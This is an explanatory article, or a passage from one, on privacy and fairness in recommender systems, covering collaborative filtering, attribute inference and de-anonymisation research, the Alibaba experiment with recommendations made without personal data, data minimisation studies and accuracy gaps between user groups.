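# Personalisation, privacy and fairness in AI recommendations to communities

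## How recommendations use personal data, and what privacy and fairness mean here

A recommender system is software that picks items for a person out of a larger set and ranks them. The items may be films, songs, news stories, flats or job openings. On social platforms they are often other people, or the groups those people belong to. Most large systems personalise their recommendations by keeping a record of what each person has done and combining it with everyone else's to choose what to show next. This raises a privacy question, because the record can reveal more than the person meant to disclose, and a fairness question, because some people get much better recommendations than others.

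A community recommendation can draw on the behaviour of a community of users, as when a music service suggests a band because people with similar listening histories play it. It can also point a person towards a community by suggesting neighbours to befriend, a local club, a place, or a nearby flat or job. Recommendations often do both, since a site that suggests a choir usually does so because similar people joined it.

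### A prediction worked by hand

The most common method is collaborative filtering, which recommends what people with similar recorded behaviour chose. Suppose a neighbourhood site asks four residents to rate five local groups from 1 to 5, and one of them, Amina, has never been to the repair café.

| | Running club | Community garden | Choir | Chess club | Repair café |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amina | 5 | 4 | 1 | 2 | ? |
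| Ben | 4 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Carla | 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Dev | 5 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The site first compares Amina with each of the others on the four groups she has rated. Her ratings differ from Dev's by 0, 0, 1 and 0, an average gap of 0.25. The average gap is 1 with Ben and 3 with Carla. The site then keeps the two closest neighbours and gives more weight to the one with the smaller gap. If the weight is, say, 1/(1 + gap), Dev gets 0.8 and Ben gets 0.5. Amina's predicted rating for the repair café is the weighted average of their ratings, (0.8 × 4 + 0.5 × 5) / 1.3, or about 4.4. The site therefore puts the café near the top of her list, using only ratings and no information about repairs or her reasons for liking anything.

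Most cells in a real ratings table are blank. MovieLens-1M is a public set of film ratings widely used in research. In the version prepared for *Unlearning Protected User Attributes in Recommendations with Adversarial Training* (Ganhör, Penz and colleagues, 2022), about a million ratings by 6,040 people fill roughly one cell in twenty. In the paper's music data, about one cell in 700 is filled. Two users may then have no item in common, so many systems compress each person's row into a short list of numbers, called an embedding, and do the same for each item. Multiplying the person's list by the item's list entry by entry and adding up the results gives the predicted score.

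Recommender systems use ratings alongside other data. In *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, Rampisela (2025) distinguishes explicit feedback, such as stars or a like button, from implicit feedback, where the system treats a click or a purchase as a sign of liking. Viewing time is also implicit feedback. Many services add the time of day and the user's location, and social platforms add contacts from friend lists or uploaded address books. Companies also infer traits that nobody supplied, such as an age band or an interest in babies, and use those as further data. The automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict someone's traits, interests or behaviour is called profiling.

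### Scoring a list

To test a recommender, researchers usually hide part of each user's history, use the rest to produce a list of recommendations, and count how many hidden items appear on it. Suppose the neighbourhood site grows to fifty groups and recommends five to Amina, whose hidden history contains three groups she joined. Two of those three are on the list, in first and third place. Recall, the share of relevant items found, is 2/3, or about 0.67.

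A second score, NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain), is also higher when the right items are nearer the top. A hit in position *p* adds 1/log₂(*p* + 1), so first place adds 1, second 0.63, third 0.5, fourth 0.43 and fifth 0.39. Amina's list totals 1.5. A perfect list, with all three groups at the top, would total 2.13, so her NDCG is 1.5/2.13, or 0.70. If her two hits were third and fifth, recall would still be 0.67 but NDCG would drop to 0.42.

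These scores mean little outside the experiment that produced them. A neural recommender called MultVAE reaches an NDCG of 0.62 on MovieLens-1M in Ganhör and colleagues' tests. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2025), who prepared the data differently in *LEGO*, report 0.04 for the same model and dataset. Such tests also count an item as a miss if there is no record of the user interacting with it, even if the user would have loved it, so they tend to understate how well a system works, as Rampisela points out.

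Within one experiment, though, the scores can show how much a given kind of data helps. Slokom, Özgöbek and Larson (2022), in *Gender In Gender Out*, trained the same recommender with and without one personal trait at a time. On a small set of film ratings, adding gender raised NDCG from 0.089 to 0.104. On the larger MovieLens-1M, it lowered the score slightly, from 0.074 to 0.073, and cut the number of different films recommended across all users from 1,988 to 1,703. Of the four traits tested on MovieLens-1M, only the user's state helped, and only a little. Most of the recommender's accuracy comes from data on past behaviour, and adding a demographic label may or may not improve it.

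### What a taste history gives away

Sensitive attributes are traits that law and ethics single out for protection, such as race, sex, health, religion and sexual orientation. A proxy is a recorded fact, such as a postcode or a listening history, from which someone can guess a sensitive attribute. Because of proxies, a database can still reveal people's gender after its "gender" column is deleted. For example, men and women differ on average in the films they watch, so an embedding that predicts viewing well will tend to separate them, even if no one intended it to.

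Ganhör and colleagues trained the recommender MultVAE only on viewing and listening records, with no gender column, and then trained a second network to guess each user's gender from the embedding. The second network's balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates for women and men, where chance is 0.5) was about 0.71 for films and 0.72 for music. Yu and colleagues got between 0.71 and 0.76 with three recommenders on MovieLens-1M. They add that retraining from scratch would not prevent such guesses, because gender was never in the training data.

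Recommendation lists reveal less about users' traits than embeddings do. Slokom and colleagues found a weak but consistent signal of those traits in the lists alone, even when the recommender had never received them. *Multi-Scenario User Profile Construction via Recommendation Lists* (2026) reports up to 76% accuracy in predicting gender on MovieLens-1M, and its strongest tests also used information about the films' content. But men make up 72% of that dataset, so always guessing "man" would be nearly as accurate. The evidence from embeddings is much stronger, but companies normally keep embeddings internal. Even with embeddings, guesses are wrong for more than a quarter of people in most of these tests. Such guesses are unreliable for any one person but accurate enough for a system to treat men and women differently as groups.

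The gender signal can be partly removed. Ganhör and colleagues trained the recommender against a network that was trained to predict users' gender, which lowered a later attacker's balanced accuracy to 0.57 for films and 0.61 for music. NDCG on films fell from 0.62 to 0.59, but it fell as much in an ordinary model trained for just as long. The method requires every training user's gender as a label, so a company that uses it has to collect that data.

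A taste history can also identify a person. In October 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental service, offered a million dollars for a better recommender and published about 100 million ratings by 480,189 subscribers for contestants to use. It had removed the names, and it assured customers that they probably could not find themselves in the data even if they knew all their own ratings. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, showed that a few facts about a subscriber's viewing can be enough to identify their record. Their program scores every record by how well it fits those facts, with more weight on films that few people rated, and declares a match only if the best record scores well above the second best.

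Eight ratings were enough to single out 99% of records, even when two of the eight were completely wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks. For 68% of records, two ratings with dates accurate to three days were enough. Without dates, the program still picked out 84% of subscribers from six correct titles out of eight, provided the films were outside the 500 most rated. This condition excludes few people, since 80% of subscribers had rated at least ten such films.

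In those tests, the researchers took the "known" facts from the records themselves. They also ran a proof-of-concept trial with outside information, using the public ratings of a few dozen Internet Movie Database users. They found two strong matches but could not confirm either. Still, one matched record pointed to the subscriber's politics and allowed guesses about his religion, neither of which his public ratings revealed.

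In the retrospective *Robust de-anonymization of large sparse datasets*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2019) explain that a few facts can together identify a person even when none of them does so alone. By then, researchers had shown this for location traces, card payments and browsing histories. Narayanan and Shmatikov concluded that protection should rest on provable guarantees such as differential privacy, which adds random noise to limit how much one person's data can change a system's output.

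### Control, or appropriate flow

What went wrong for the Netflix subscribers depends on how one defines privacy. Most privacy law is based on the idea of control. People have a right to give or withhold their information, and they exercise it through consent. In *Murky Consent*, the legal scholar Daniel Solove (2024) describes the American version, in which an organisation posts a notice and people count as having agreed if they keep using the service or don't opt out. *The Traditionalist Approach to Privacy* finds the same ideal in Canadian and European policy, where officials speak of giving people full control over their data.

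The information scientist Helen Nissenbaum proposed a rival view in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004). Information should flow according to the norms of the setting it came from, and a flow that breaks those norms violates privacy. A patient expects a doctor to pass test results to a specialist, but not to sell them to a marketing firm. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) divides a norm into five parts: the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the condition under which it is shared. For example, a widow might join a local bereavement group and give the organiser her name in confidence. If the site then suggests the group to her neighbours and mentions that she belongs, both the recipient and the condition have changed. On this view, the site has wronged her even if its terms of service allowed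 it. By the same reasoning, collecting data is not harmful in itself.

*A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (Nissenbaum, 2011) makes a strong case against relying on consent. Accurate privacy notices are too long for anyone to read, while notices short enough to read leave out the details that matter. Nissenbaum calls this the "transparency paradox". Surgery patients also sign forms they barely understand, but they are protected by medical training, licensing and professional codes. Online, the consent form is the only protection. Collaborative filtering makes the problem worse because one person's data affects another's privacy. If Amina refuses to state her gender but enough other users state theirs, the site can train a program to guess hers.

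She acknowledges a gap in her own theory. She holds that it can deal with a company that infers a sensitive fact from a harmless one, but raw data are harder. Norms apply to information that means something to people, such as a diagnosis or a salary. They don't cover mouse clicks and bare coordinates, which appear to mean nothing in themselves, yet recommenders run largely on clicks and similar traces. Consent also has a practical advantage, because a regulator can check whether somebody ticked a box, while there is no settled custom yet for how a video feed may use the fact that a user paused.

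### Fair to whom

User-side fairness means that different users, or groups of users, get recommendations of comparable quality. Provider-side fairness means that those being recommended, such as sellers, musicians, club organisers, or applicants whom a hiring site ranks for recruiters, get a fair share of exposure, which is how often and how high in the list they appear. Improving one kind of fairness can worsen the other. Rampisela gives the example of a film service that recommends niche titles to everyone, which spreads exposure more evenly but gives most viewers worse recommendations. In friend suggestions, each person both receives recommendations and is recommended to others. Some researchers don't accept equal quality as the goal for users and would give paying customers better recommendations than non-paying ones.

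A second distinction, independent of the first, is between group and individual fairness. Group fairness compares averages between groups, such as women and men or different age bands. Individual fairness requires that similar people get similar treatment, but there is no agreed measure of similarity, so in practice researchers often just measure how much quality varies from person to person. *Stairway to Fairness* (Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues, 2025) applied both tests to the same recommendations using the Gini index, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone does equally well and approaches 1 when one person gets everything. For the best of the language models asked to recommend films, the index was 0.13 between groups defined by gender, age and occupation together, and 0.71 between individuals.

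So a system can look fair on average and still serve people within every group very unequally. It is harder to say how much of the 0.71 is unfairness, because some of the inequality between individuals comes from the difficulty of the task. About 62% of those users got no hit in their ten recommendations, and with that many zeros the index could not be below 0.62.

### Where unequal recommendations come from

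A group can get worse service without anyone intending it. One cause is that small groups produce little data. In the table of local groups, Carla likes what the others dislike. If her rating of the repair café were missing, the same method would use Dev's and Ben's ratings and predict about 4.5, but her actual rating is 1. A better formula would lower its prediction for Carla when people with opposite tastes rate something highly, but it would still have no data from anyone who resembles her. Larger systems have a milder form of this problem, because training reduces the total error and the majority contributes most of that total. In Ganhör and colleagues' music data, women are 22% of the users and account for only 16% of the listening records.

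*A Survey on Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems* (2023) found no agreed definition of popularity bias. The most useful definition for questions of fairness is the tendency to recommend popular items more than users' own histories warrant, since recommending a popular film to someone who likes popular films is not a fault. *Popularity Bias in Recommendation* (2020) traces the bias both to the data, in which a few items collect most of the ratings, and to algorithms that amplify this skew. *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Recommendation* (Abdollahpouri and Burke, 2019) divided film viewers into niche, diverse and blockbuster-focused groups and found that many algorithms gave even the niche viewers lists full of popular films.

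A niche user is someone whose history consists mostly of unpopular items, but studies use different cutoffs. *Identifying and Upweighting Power-Niche Users to Mitigate Popularity Bias in Recommendations* (2025) counts how many people used each item, averages that count over a user's history, and calls the user niche if the average falls below the median. This definition makes about half of all users niche. Many of these niche users are very active, so a lack of data cannot fully explain why they get poor recommendations.

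Past recommendations also affect the data that a system learns from. Suppose a choir has 12 members, a chess club has 10, and newcomers like both equally. The site shows only the larger group to its next 100 newcomers, and ten of them join. The choir now has 22 members and the chess club still has 10. Nobody's taste has changed, but the choir now looks more than twice as popular in the record, and a system retrained on that record will favour it more strongly. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (Ekstrand, Das, Burke and colleagues, 2021) treats fairness over time as a separate subject from fairness to users and to providers. This feedback can also distort tests in which researchers hide part of the history and try to recover it, because that history partly results from earlier recommendations.

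### Why testing for unfairness takes personal data

Personal data improves recommendations, but using it reduces people's privacy. Auditors also need this data to check whether some people get worse recommendations than others. Data minimisation, the legal principle that an organisation may collect and use only the data necessary for a stated purpose, can therefore make unfairness harder to detect. For example, a service that never asks users their ethnicity holds less sensitive data about them, but its operators cannot easily check whether it gives one ethnic group worse recommendations.

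Researchers often lack the personal data they need to check whether recommendations are fair. *Hidden Author Bias in Book Recommendation* (2022) reports that the usual rating datasets lack the information needed to see which social groups lose out when popular items crowd out the rest. Rampisela and colleagues had to drop every film viewer who had not stated a gender, age or occupation, so their results leave out people who kept those details private. Even when such details are available, combining them can produce very small groups. When Rampisela and colleagues split job seekers by degree, experience and field of study together, half the groups had seven members or fewer, and the smallest had one.

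They also tested whether measures of individual fairness, which don't need labels for sensitive attributes, could replace measures of group fairness. On two of the three individual measures, the model that was fairest to individuals was also the fairest to groups. But no individual measure consistently ranked all the models in the same order as any group measure, and none can show which group is doing badly.

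## What happened when Alibaba recommended without personal data

Tests on hidden histories measure how well a system predicts, but not what shoppers and sellers lose when it predicts badly. Finding that out requires taking personal data away from a working system and watching what people do. Alibaba, which runs China's largest online marketplace, did this on a summer day in 2019 with no sales campaign running. *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) reports the results for 555,800 customers. *How Recommendation Affects Customer Search* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses the same experiment to follow those customers from the homepage to the search bar.

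The marketplace had two billion product listings. Customers who opened its app saw a homepage with an endless feed of products. A collaborative-filtering system normally chose these products, and none were paid placements. The researchers randomly divided visitors to this page into two groups. For the control group, the algorithm used data on products, sellers and the customer, including demographics and past browsing, clicks and purchases. For the treated group, it used only the data on products and sellers.

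Customers in the control group clicked on 4.5% of the products they saw on the homepage, compared with 1.1% in the treated group, a fall of 75%. Treated customers also scrolled less and saw a third fewer products, so their total clicks fell by 84%. They placed 86% fewer orders from the homepage, and the value of those purchases fell by 81%. Because customers were assigned at random and the groups were so large, chance cannot explain these differences.

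### How the page filled up with household goods

Without a customer's history, the algorithm ranked products by popularity alone. Suppose 6% of women and no men would click on a dress, while 4% of women and 4% of men would click on a roll of bin bags. If half the customers are women, only 3% of all customers would click on the dress. A popularity ranking therefore puts the bin bags first on everyone's page, even though women are more likely to click on the dress.

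The whole homepage changed in a similar way. The average treated customer saw fewer than four items of clothing, compared with about 42 for the average control customer. Views of furniture and groceries, broad categories that include pillows, tableware and bin bags, more than quadrupled. Yuan and colleagues' figures imply that these two categories grew from 13% to 83% of what a customer saw. The thousand most-shown products accounted for almost 90% of all views. According to CKGSB (2024), the Beijing business school where Sun is a professor, the number of different products on the homepage fell from 4 million to about 280,000.

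Popularity reflects what other customers did, so the treated customers were still getting a community recommendation. It was based on the whole community instead of the people most like them.

### Who lost most

Small and medium-sized sellers lost 54% of their homepage views and 90% of their homepage sales, according to CKGSB, while leading sellers lost 27% and 79%. *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* (2023), a summary from USC Marshall, the American business school where Sun also worked, says large, well-known merchants were not significantly affected, which is hard to reconcile with a 79% loss of sales. The abstract of a 2024 summary in Harvard Business Review says larger sellers received more exposure. This can be true only of their share of views, which rose because their views fell by 27% while views of the whole page fell by 34%.

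Small sellers did much worse when Alibaba turned off collaborative filtering, even though collaborative filtering is biased towards popular goods. A recommender with this bias can still spread exposure far more widely than a bestseller list does.

USC Marshall reports that, among customers, the falls were steepest for women, newer customers and people in smaller cities and towns. The result for newer customers is a little surprising, because the site has the least data about them to take away. Yuan and colleagues found that experienced customers adapted better, perhaps because they already knew how to find things for themselves. The near-disappearance of clothing may explain part of the loss among women.

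Bolton, Holmström and colleagues (2021), including Sun, gave an earlier account of the experiment in *Understanding Big Data*, written for the Luohan Academy, a research institute that Alibaba founded. They warned that overly strict privacy rules would also hurt disabled people and others who need medical or financial services online. That may be true, but the experiment doesn't provide evidence for it because it was run on a shopping homepage.

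### What shoppers did instead

The 81% fall covers purchases made through the homepage feed. Treated customers could still use the search bar, which worked as usual, and many did. The table gives Yuan and colleagues' averages per customer, except for orders, which are per hundred customers. The change across both channels is calculated from these averages.

| | Homepage: with data → without | Search: with data → without | Both together |
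|---|---|---|---|
| Products viewed | 117 → 78 | 120 → 129 | −13% |
| Products clicked | 5.3 → 0.9 | 4.9 → 5.2 | −40% |
| Orders per 100 customers | 2.2 → 0.3 | 10.6 → 11.4 | −9% |
| Purchase value | 1.36 → 0.26 | 9.11 → 9.69 | −5% |

Search made up for about half of the lost purchase value and two-fifths of the lost orders. Across both channels, customers spent about 5% less. That estimate is imprecise because a few expensive purchases can change it a lot, and the data are compatible with anything from a fall of roughly 11% to no fall. The estimate for the number of orders is more precise, with a fall of about 9%, give or take two points.

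The overall loss is so much smaller than 81% mainly because the homepage feed brought in only 13% of the control group's spending. If the feed had sold nothing and nobody had turned to search instead, total spending would have dropped by 13%. But Bolton and colleagues wrote that without personal data "transactions fall by a whopping 86%", and concluded that the market would shrink vastly. The experiment supports the 86% figure for only one page of the site, not their conclusion about the market.

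Some customers used search to find what the homepage no longer showed them. When the homepage showed less of the category a customer had clicked on most over the previous month, views of that category in search rose by about 10%, and the queries became longer and more specific. But views of furniture and groceries in search also rose, by 26%, and there people used more general queries. Yuan and colleagues take this as a sign that the homepage had given customers new wants. Furniture and groceries account for almost half of the extra products that customers viewed in search when their recommendations didn't use personal data. So part of what looks like compensation was customers following up on products the homepage had shown them, such as bin bags.

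### How far the result reaches

The experiment's design understates the harm of a general ban on personal data in two ways. Search kept its usual data, which a law would probably restrict too, although search suffers less because customers type in what they want. The experiment also lasted less than a day. Over months, customers who kept seeing a dull homepage might learn to search or go to a competitor, and small sellers who lost most of their homepage sales might close. Yuan and colleagues caution against applying their findings to longer periods for much the same reasons.

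The data-free list could have been better, however. Yuan and colleagues describe recommending popular products as the best a platform can do without personal data. This gives each product, taken singly, the best chance of suiting an average customer, but it is a poor way to put together a page. In the example of the dress and the bin bags, a page with one of each has something for everybody, while a page with ten kinds of bin bag does not. A shop designing a homepage for strangers would be unlikely to give five-sixths of it to furniture and groceries. It could reserve places for each category, or ask visitors what they came for. The researchers tested only one data-free list, and they accept that platforms might redesign the page and re-optimise the algorithm if the data were permanently unavailable.

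A person could also choose the products. *The Editor vs. the Algorithm*, a field experiment in online news, found that personalised recommendations could get more engagement from readers than a human editor's selection, but that the editor did better when the algorithm had little data on the reader or when news was breaking. An editor could not review all two billion listings, but could choose 117 products, the number that the average customer in Alibaba's control group saw on the homepage.

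Three of the main paper's five authors worked at Alibaba, which has an obvious interest in showing that privacy rules are expensive. Random assignment makes it hard for that interest to distort the measurements, and the companion paper includes the search figures needed to work out the smaller total. But random assignment doesn't control which figure gets emphasised. Summaries of the experiment lead with the 81%, and very few mention the 5%.

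### Keeping only the most useful records

Alibaba compared recommendations that used all of a customer's personal data with recommendations that used none. Most privacy rules require something in between, and there is reason to think that the first few records about a person are worth much more than later ones. In *The Editor vs. the Algorithm*, extra data on a reader improved the recommendations, but the economic returns diminished rapidly.

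European law requires data minimisation, but it can also be a technique, in which an algorithm keeps the records most useful for predicting what a user wants and withholds the rest from the recommender. Biega, Potash and colleagues (2020) gave two exact definitions in *Operationalizing the Legal Principle of Data Minimization for Personalization*. In both, *k* is the smallest number of records a system can keep for every user without the loss of quality exceeding a set limit, λ. Global minimisation applies that limit to the average loss across users, while per-user minimisation applies it to each user's loss. Suppose λ is 0.1, nine users out of ten lose nothing and the tenth loses 0.5. The average loss is 0.05, so the system passes the global test but fails the per-user one.

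Biega and colleagues tried this on film ratings from about 2,500 MovieLens users. They set aside 30% of the users and gave the recommender only 1, 3, 7, 15 or 100 of each person's available ratings. They measured how well it predicted the same people's other ratings using the root mean squared error, which is roughly the typical error in stars but counts large errors more heavily. They tested a neighbour method, much like the one that predicted Amina's rating of the repair café, and matrix factorisation, which uses embeddings.

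With all the data, the neighbour method's error was 0.915 and matrix factorisation's was 0.818, on a scale from half a star to five stars. With seven randomly chosen ratings per user, which meant withholding 90% of these users' data, the errors rose to 1.013 and 0.843. With one rating per user, they were 1.062 and 0.876. Matrix factorisation with one rating per user was therefore more accurate than the neighbour method with all the data. A company that wants to hold less data may gain more from changing its algorithm than from deliberating over which records to delete.

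Which records the system keeps also matters. The neighbour method did best with the films that most other people had rated, because it can compare two users only on films both have rated. With seven of those films, its error was 0.966. Matrix factorisation did badly with each user's favourites, and its error rose from 0.886 with one favourite to 0.974 with seven. Biega and colleagues suggest that favourites alone misrepresent a user's taste.

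These losses look small partly because the test was easy. Three neighbouring values, 3, 3.5 and 4 stars, make up 61% of the ratings, so a program that always guesses about 3.5 will seldom be far out. Matrix factorisation also predicts each rating by adding the overall average, the user's tendency to rate high or low, the film's tendency to get high or low ratings, and the match between the user's taste and the film. With only one rating from a user, the match contributes little, and the order of the list depends mostly on how much people in general like each film. Yet NDCG, the score for the order, was 0.793 both with one rating and with all of them, so a longer personal history did not measurably improve the ranking.

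When Alibaba recommended products without using personal history, the click-through rate fell by three-quarters. The most likely reason for the contrast with the MovieLens result is that the MovieLens test used films people had already chosen to watch. Predicting how much someone liked a film they picked is much easier than finding, among two billion products, the few they might want.

### The uneven loss behind a small average

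Individual users could lose a lot of recommendation quality even when the average barely changed. Biega and colleagues used six characteristics, including the number of ratings, the popularity of the films and the user's similarity to others, to try to predict who would lose most. These explained at most about 10% of the variation in loss for the neighbour method. They explained more for matrix factorisation when the system kept only favourites or only least favourites, but still no more than 40%, so a company could not easily tell in advance which users would get poor recommendations.

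With the neighbour method, users with the smallest errors before minimisation did tend to lose the most accuracy. Biega and colleagues call these users "underserved", but a small error means that the system was serving them well. This pattern is partly to be expected, since their predictions had the most accuracy to lose. Biega and colleagues also think it plausible that minimisation hurts marginalised groups, because a system can serve the majority well with a few records from each person but needs more from everyone else. They did not compare groups, so this remained a conjecture.

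The experiment also depended on other people's data. The recommender had the full histories of the remaining 70% of users, and those histories made a handful of ratings from everyone else so useful. Biega and colleagues suggest that a company might gather such data in a market without minimisation rules, in which case the privacy of people in one country would depend on people in another having less. A system also generally has to examine all of a person's records before it can tell which are informative, or how much removing them would reduce quality.

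The gain in privacy was modest. Biega and colleagues counted the fewest ratings needed to single out a user in the data, assuming an attacker knew the most revealing ones. With up to 100 ratings per person, the average was about 1.6. With only seven, it was 1.9 if the system kept ratings at random and 2.3 if it kept those of the most-watched films. A leaked profile of seven films exposes less about a person than a full history does, but someone who knows two or three of the films may still be able to tell whose it is.

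### Accuracy and two kinds of fairness

Five years later, in *Less Data, More Questions*, Bufi, Paparella and colleagues used the same ways of choosing records and measured fairness as well as accuracy. They ran five recommenders on MovieLens-1M and on Ambar, a music dataset. They measured user-side fairness by how much recommendation quality differs between groups of users, and provider-side fairness by how unevenly the system exposes different categories of items. Lower values are fairer on both measures. The table shows results for a neighbour method on Ambar when the system keeps seven records per user. The full-data values are calculated from the percentage changes that Bufi and colleagues report.

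| Records kept | Accuracy (NDCG) | Gap between user groups | Unevenness of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.132 | 0.060 | 0.82 |
| Seven at random | 0.057 | 0.032 | 0.71 |
| Seven favourites | 0.109 | 0.036 | 0.73 |
| Seven least favourites | 0.035 | 0.015 | 0.57 |
| Seven most widely rated | 0.094 | 0.053 | 1.09 |
| Seven closest to the average item | 0.029 | 0.008 | 0.49 |
| Seven with the most varied ratings | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.67 |

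Accuracy fell much more than in the earlier study. With seven random records per user, it fell by 57%, and with only one, it fell by 97%, making the recommendations useless. Bufi and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between results using up to 100 records per user and those using full data.

The gap between user groups narrowed in every row, and Bufi and colleagues conclude that minimisation often improves fairness to users. Much of this is levelling down, because the difference between groups has to be small when nobody gets good recommendations. It is better to measure the gap relative to average accuracy. The gap was 46% of the average with full data and 57% with seven random records, so the groups had moved further apart in relative terms. Keeping favourites worked better, shrinking the gap to 33% of the average while accuracy fell by only 17%. The absolute gap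 can also widen. When LightGCN, a recommender that treats users and items as a network, kept seven least favourites, it lost 74% of its accuracy and the gap between groups more than doubled.

The choice of records mattered even more for the artists and other providers. Keeping the most widely rated items preserved accuracy fairly well but made exposure 32% more uneven, because a system that has only the popular part of each person's history recommends more of the same. Alibaba's homepage filled up with household goods for much the same reason. Keeping records close to the average item made exposure 40% more even but reduced accuracy by 78%. On this dataset, keeping favourites was the best compromise, with exposure 11% more even than under full data. But when the system kept only one favourite per person, exposure became 78% more uneven.

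Other researchers found that nearly all the versions of data minimisation they tested made fairness worse. *The trade-off between data minimization and fairness in collaborative filtering* tested active learning, in which the system chooses a few items for each user to rate and collects no other ratings. The two results may conflict less than they seem to. Active learning can keep recommendations accurate for most people, and then no general drop in accuracy hides the gap between groups.

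Biega's and Bufi's teams also excluded anyone with fewer than 45 ratings. That is sensible for an experiment about deleting records, but it leaves out new and occasional users, and newer customers were among those who lost most at Alibaba. No comparable field experiment has yet measured what a working marketplace would lose by keeping only, say, a customer's last twenty clicks.

One response to the uneven losses is to vary the number of records kept for each user. *What Data is Really Necessary* (2025) argues that the amount of data a recommender needs depends on the user, and looks for the smallest set that meets a performance target for each person. This deals with the per-user problem directly, but Carla, whose tastes nobody else in the neighbourhood shares, would have to hand over more of her history than Amina to get equally good suggestions.

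## Film, music and news recommenders that serve some groups worse

Carla gets poor suggestions because nobody else on the neighbourhood site shares her tastes. Researchers usually report one accuracy score averaged over all users, which makes it harder to tell whether a whole group, such as women or older people, also gets poor suggestions. In *All The Cool Kids, How Do They Fit In?*, Ekstrand, Tian and colleagues (2018) split that average by age and gender. They trained collaborative-filtering recommenders on film ratings from MovieLens-1M and listening records from the music site Last.fm, hid part of each user's history for testing, and calculated NDCG for each group.

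Accuracy differed between groups on both kinds of data. According to *Fairness in Information Access Systems*, the differences between women and men were statistically significant, while those between age groups were significant only in some cases. A group's size did not reliably predict how accurate its recommendations were. *Revisiting Popularity and Demographic Biases in Recommender Evaluation and Effectiveness* (2021) reproduced the gaps by age and gender, and also compared users by country and by how much they used the service.

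### The gap between group averages

If *q(u)* is the accuracy score for user *u*, the average for a group *G* with *n* members is

mean(*G*) = (1/*n*) × Σ *q(u)*, summed over the users in *G*

and the gap between groups A and B is mean(A) − mean(B). Suppose a service has 900 majority users with an average recall of 0.30 and 100 minority users with 0.18. The overall average is (900 × 0.30 + 100 × 0.18) / 1,000, or 0.288. The minority's recommendations are 40% worse, yet they pull the published score only 0.012 below the majority's.

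A recommender can serve one group worse even when it treats everyone alike. In *Consumer Fairness in Recommender Systems*, Boratto, Fenu and colleagues (2022) tested ten recommenders on MovieLens-1M, including one that suggests the most popular films. That recommender's average NDCG, a measure of ranking quality, was 0.110, and its score was 0.035 higher for men than for women. Since men are 72% of the users, that means about 0.120 for men and 0.085 for women. Popularity in this dataset mostly reflects men's choices, so even a list that ignores personal data suits men better. The gap was similar, at 0.038, for a neighbour method that compares films, but only 0.016 to 0.020 for three methods that use embeddings.

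The pattern was reversed in a small set of 268 Last.fm users, where the smaller gender group got better recommendations from all ten recommenders. The difference was statistically significant for seven of them. Neither a group's smaller size nor its poor results on another site is therefore enough to predict that it will get worse recommendations.

Ekstrand and colleagues also looked for the cause of the gaps. Any difference in how many items women and men had rated, which could make one group easier to predict, did not explain them. The researchers then discarded records at random until both genders were equally represented in the training data, and retrained the recommenders. The gaps shrank substantially, so the gender imbalance in the data was part of the cause. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* points out that this method is good for finding a cause but questionable for running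 a service, since it discards data only because one group supplied more of it.

### Gaps with an explanation

Some gaps shrink or disappear once researchers account for differences between the groups. *FairTest* (2015) describes a film recommender that suggested films with slightly higher overall scores to men than to women, and to older users than to younger ones. Once the researchers controlled for each user's past taste for high- or low-scoring films, the gender difference was no longer significant and the age difference was less than half as large. They attributed the original gaps to "simple and natural differences in user inclinations".

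That conclusion is slightly too reassuring. Most of the raters were men, so a film that women love and men dislike gets a mediocre score. A woman who watches such films then appears to have a taste for low-scoring films, and controlling for that taste removes some of the bias the test was meant to find.

*Fairness in Information Access Systems* discusses a similar result from a search engine. Younger users were less satisfied than older ones, but the difference almost vanished when researchers compared only searches of similar type and difficulty. According to the survey, younger people were typing queries that the system handled badly, which explains the unfairness but does not excuse it, because they still get worse results. The finding does show engineers which queries to work on. The survey also warns that matching searches in this way discards any search without a counterpart in the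 other group, and the unfairness may lie in those searches.

### Communities of newspaper readers

Age and gender are only two ways of dividing users, and many services don't record them. Steindl (2024), in *Evaluating the Fairness of News Recommender Algorithms Within Detected User Communities*, looked for groups in users' behaviour instead, using data from the website of the Austrian newspaper *DER STANDARD*. Its readers can comment on articles, vote other people's comments up or down, and follow one another.

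Steindl built several networks of readers. One links two readers if either has upvoted the other's comments, and more votes make the link stronger. Others use article clicks, comments or follows. The networks cover January 2017 to December 2018. Steindl trained and tested the recommenders on articles and clicks from January to August 2019, so clicks used to place readers in communities could not also count as correct recommendations.

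Two programs then divided each network into communities. One of them, Louvain, looks for groups with more links inside them than chance would produce. Each group adds this amount to a score called modularity:

(links inside the group / all links) − (the group's share of all link ends)²

In a network of 100 links, a group that contains 40 of the links and whose members hold half of all link ends contributes 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15. The other program, Infomap, models a walker who follows links at random and searches for the groups that allow the shortest description of the walk. The walker tends to stay in these groups for a long time. Steindl chose the network on which the two programs gave the most similar results, took the better of the two divisions and kept the large communities.

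Steindl tested standard collaborative-filtering methods (nearest neighbours, matrix factorisation and a variational autoencoder, which is a neural network that compresses a reader's clicks and tries to reconstruct them) and one method designed for fairness, Ganhör and colleagues' adversarial method. Ganhör and colleagues had used it to hide users' gender, and Steindl used it to try to hide which community a reader belonged to. Steindl scored the recommendations on accuracy, coverage, diversity and novelty.

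The differences between communities varied considerably with the algorithm and the score, so no single figure can show how much worse one community's news is, and a newspaper that checked only one score could easily reach the wrong conclusion. The number and size of the communities also changed considerably when Steindl changed the minimum strength a link needed to count. Changing that threshold moves readers from one group to another, which may change the measured gap even when the recommendations stay the same.

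With this approach, readers don't have to state their gender or ethnicity, but the gain in privacy is doubtful because a record of whose political comments someone upvotes can reveal more than either. Steindl also had to assume that each reader belongs to one community and stays in it. The study covers registered, active readers, so it leaves out the occasional visitors for whom a recommender has the least data. News sites also mostly recommend articles by their content, because a new article has few clicks for collaborative filtering to use, so the results are better evidence about these algorithms than about the news recommendations most readers get.

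### Inequality inside a group

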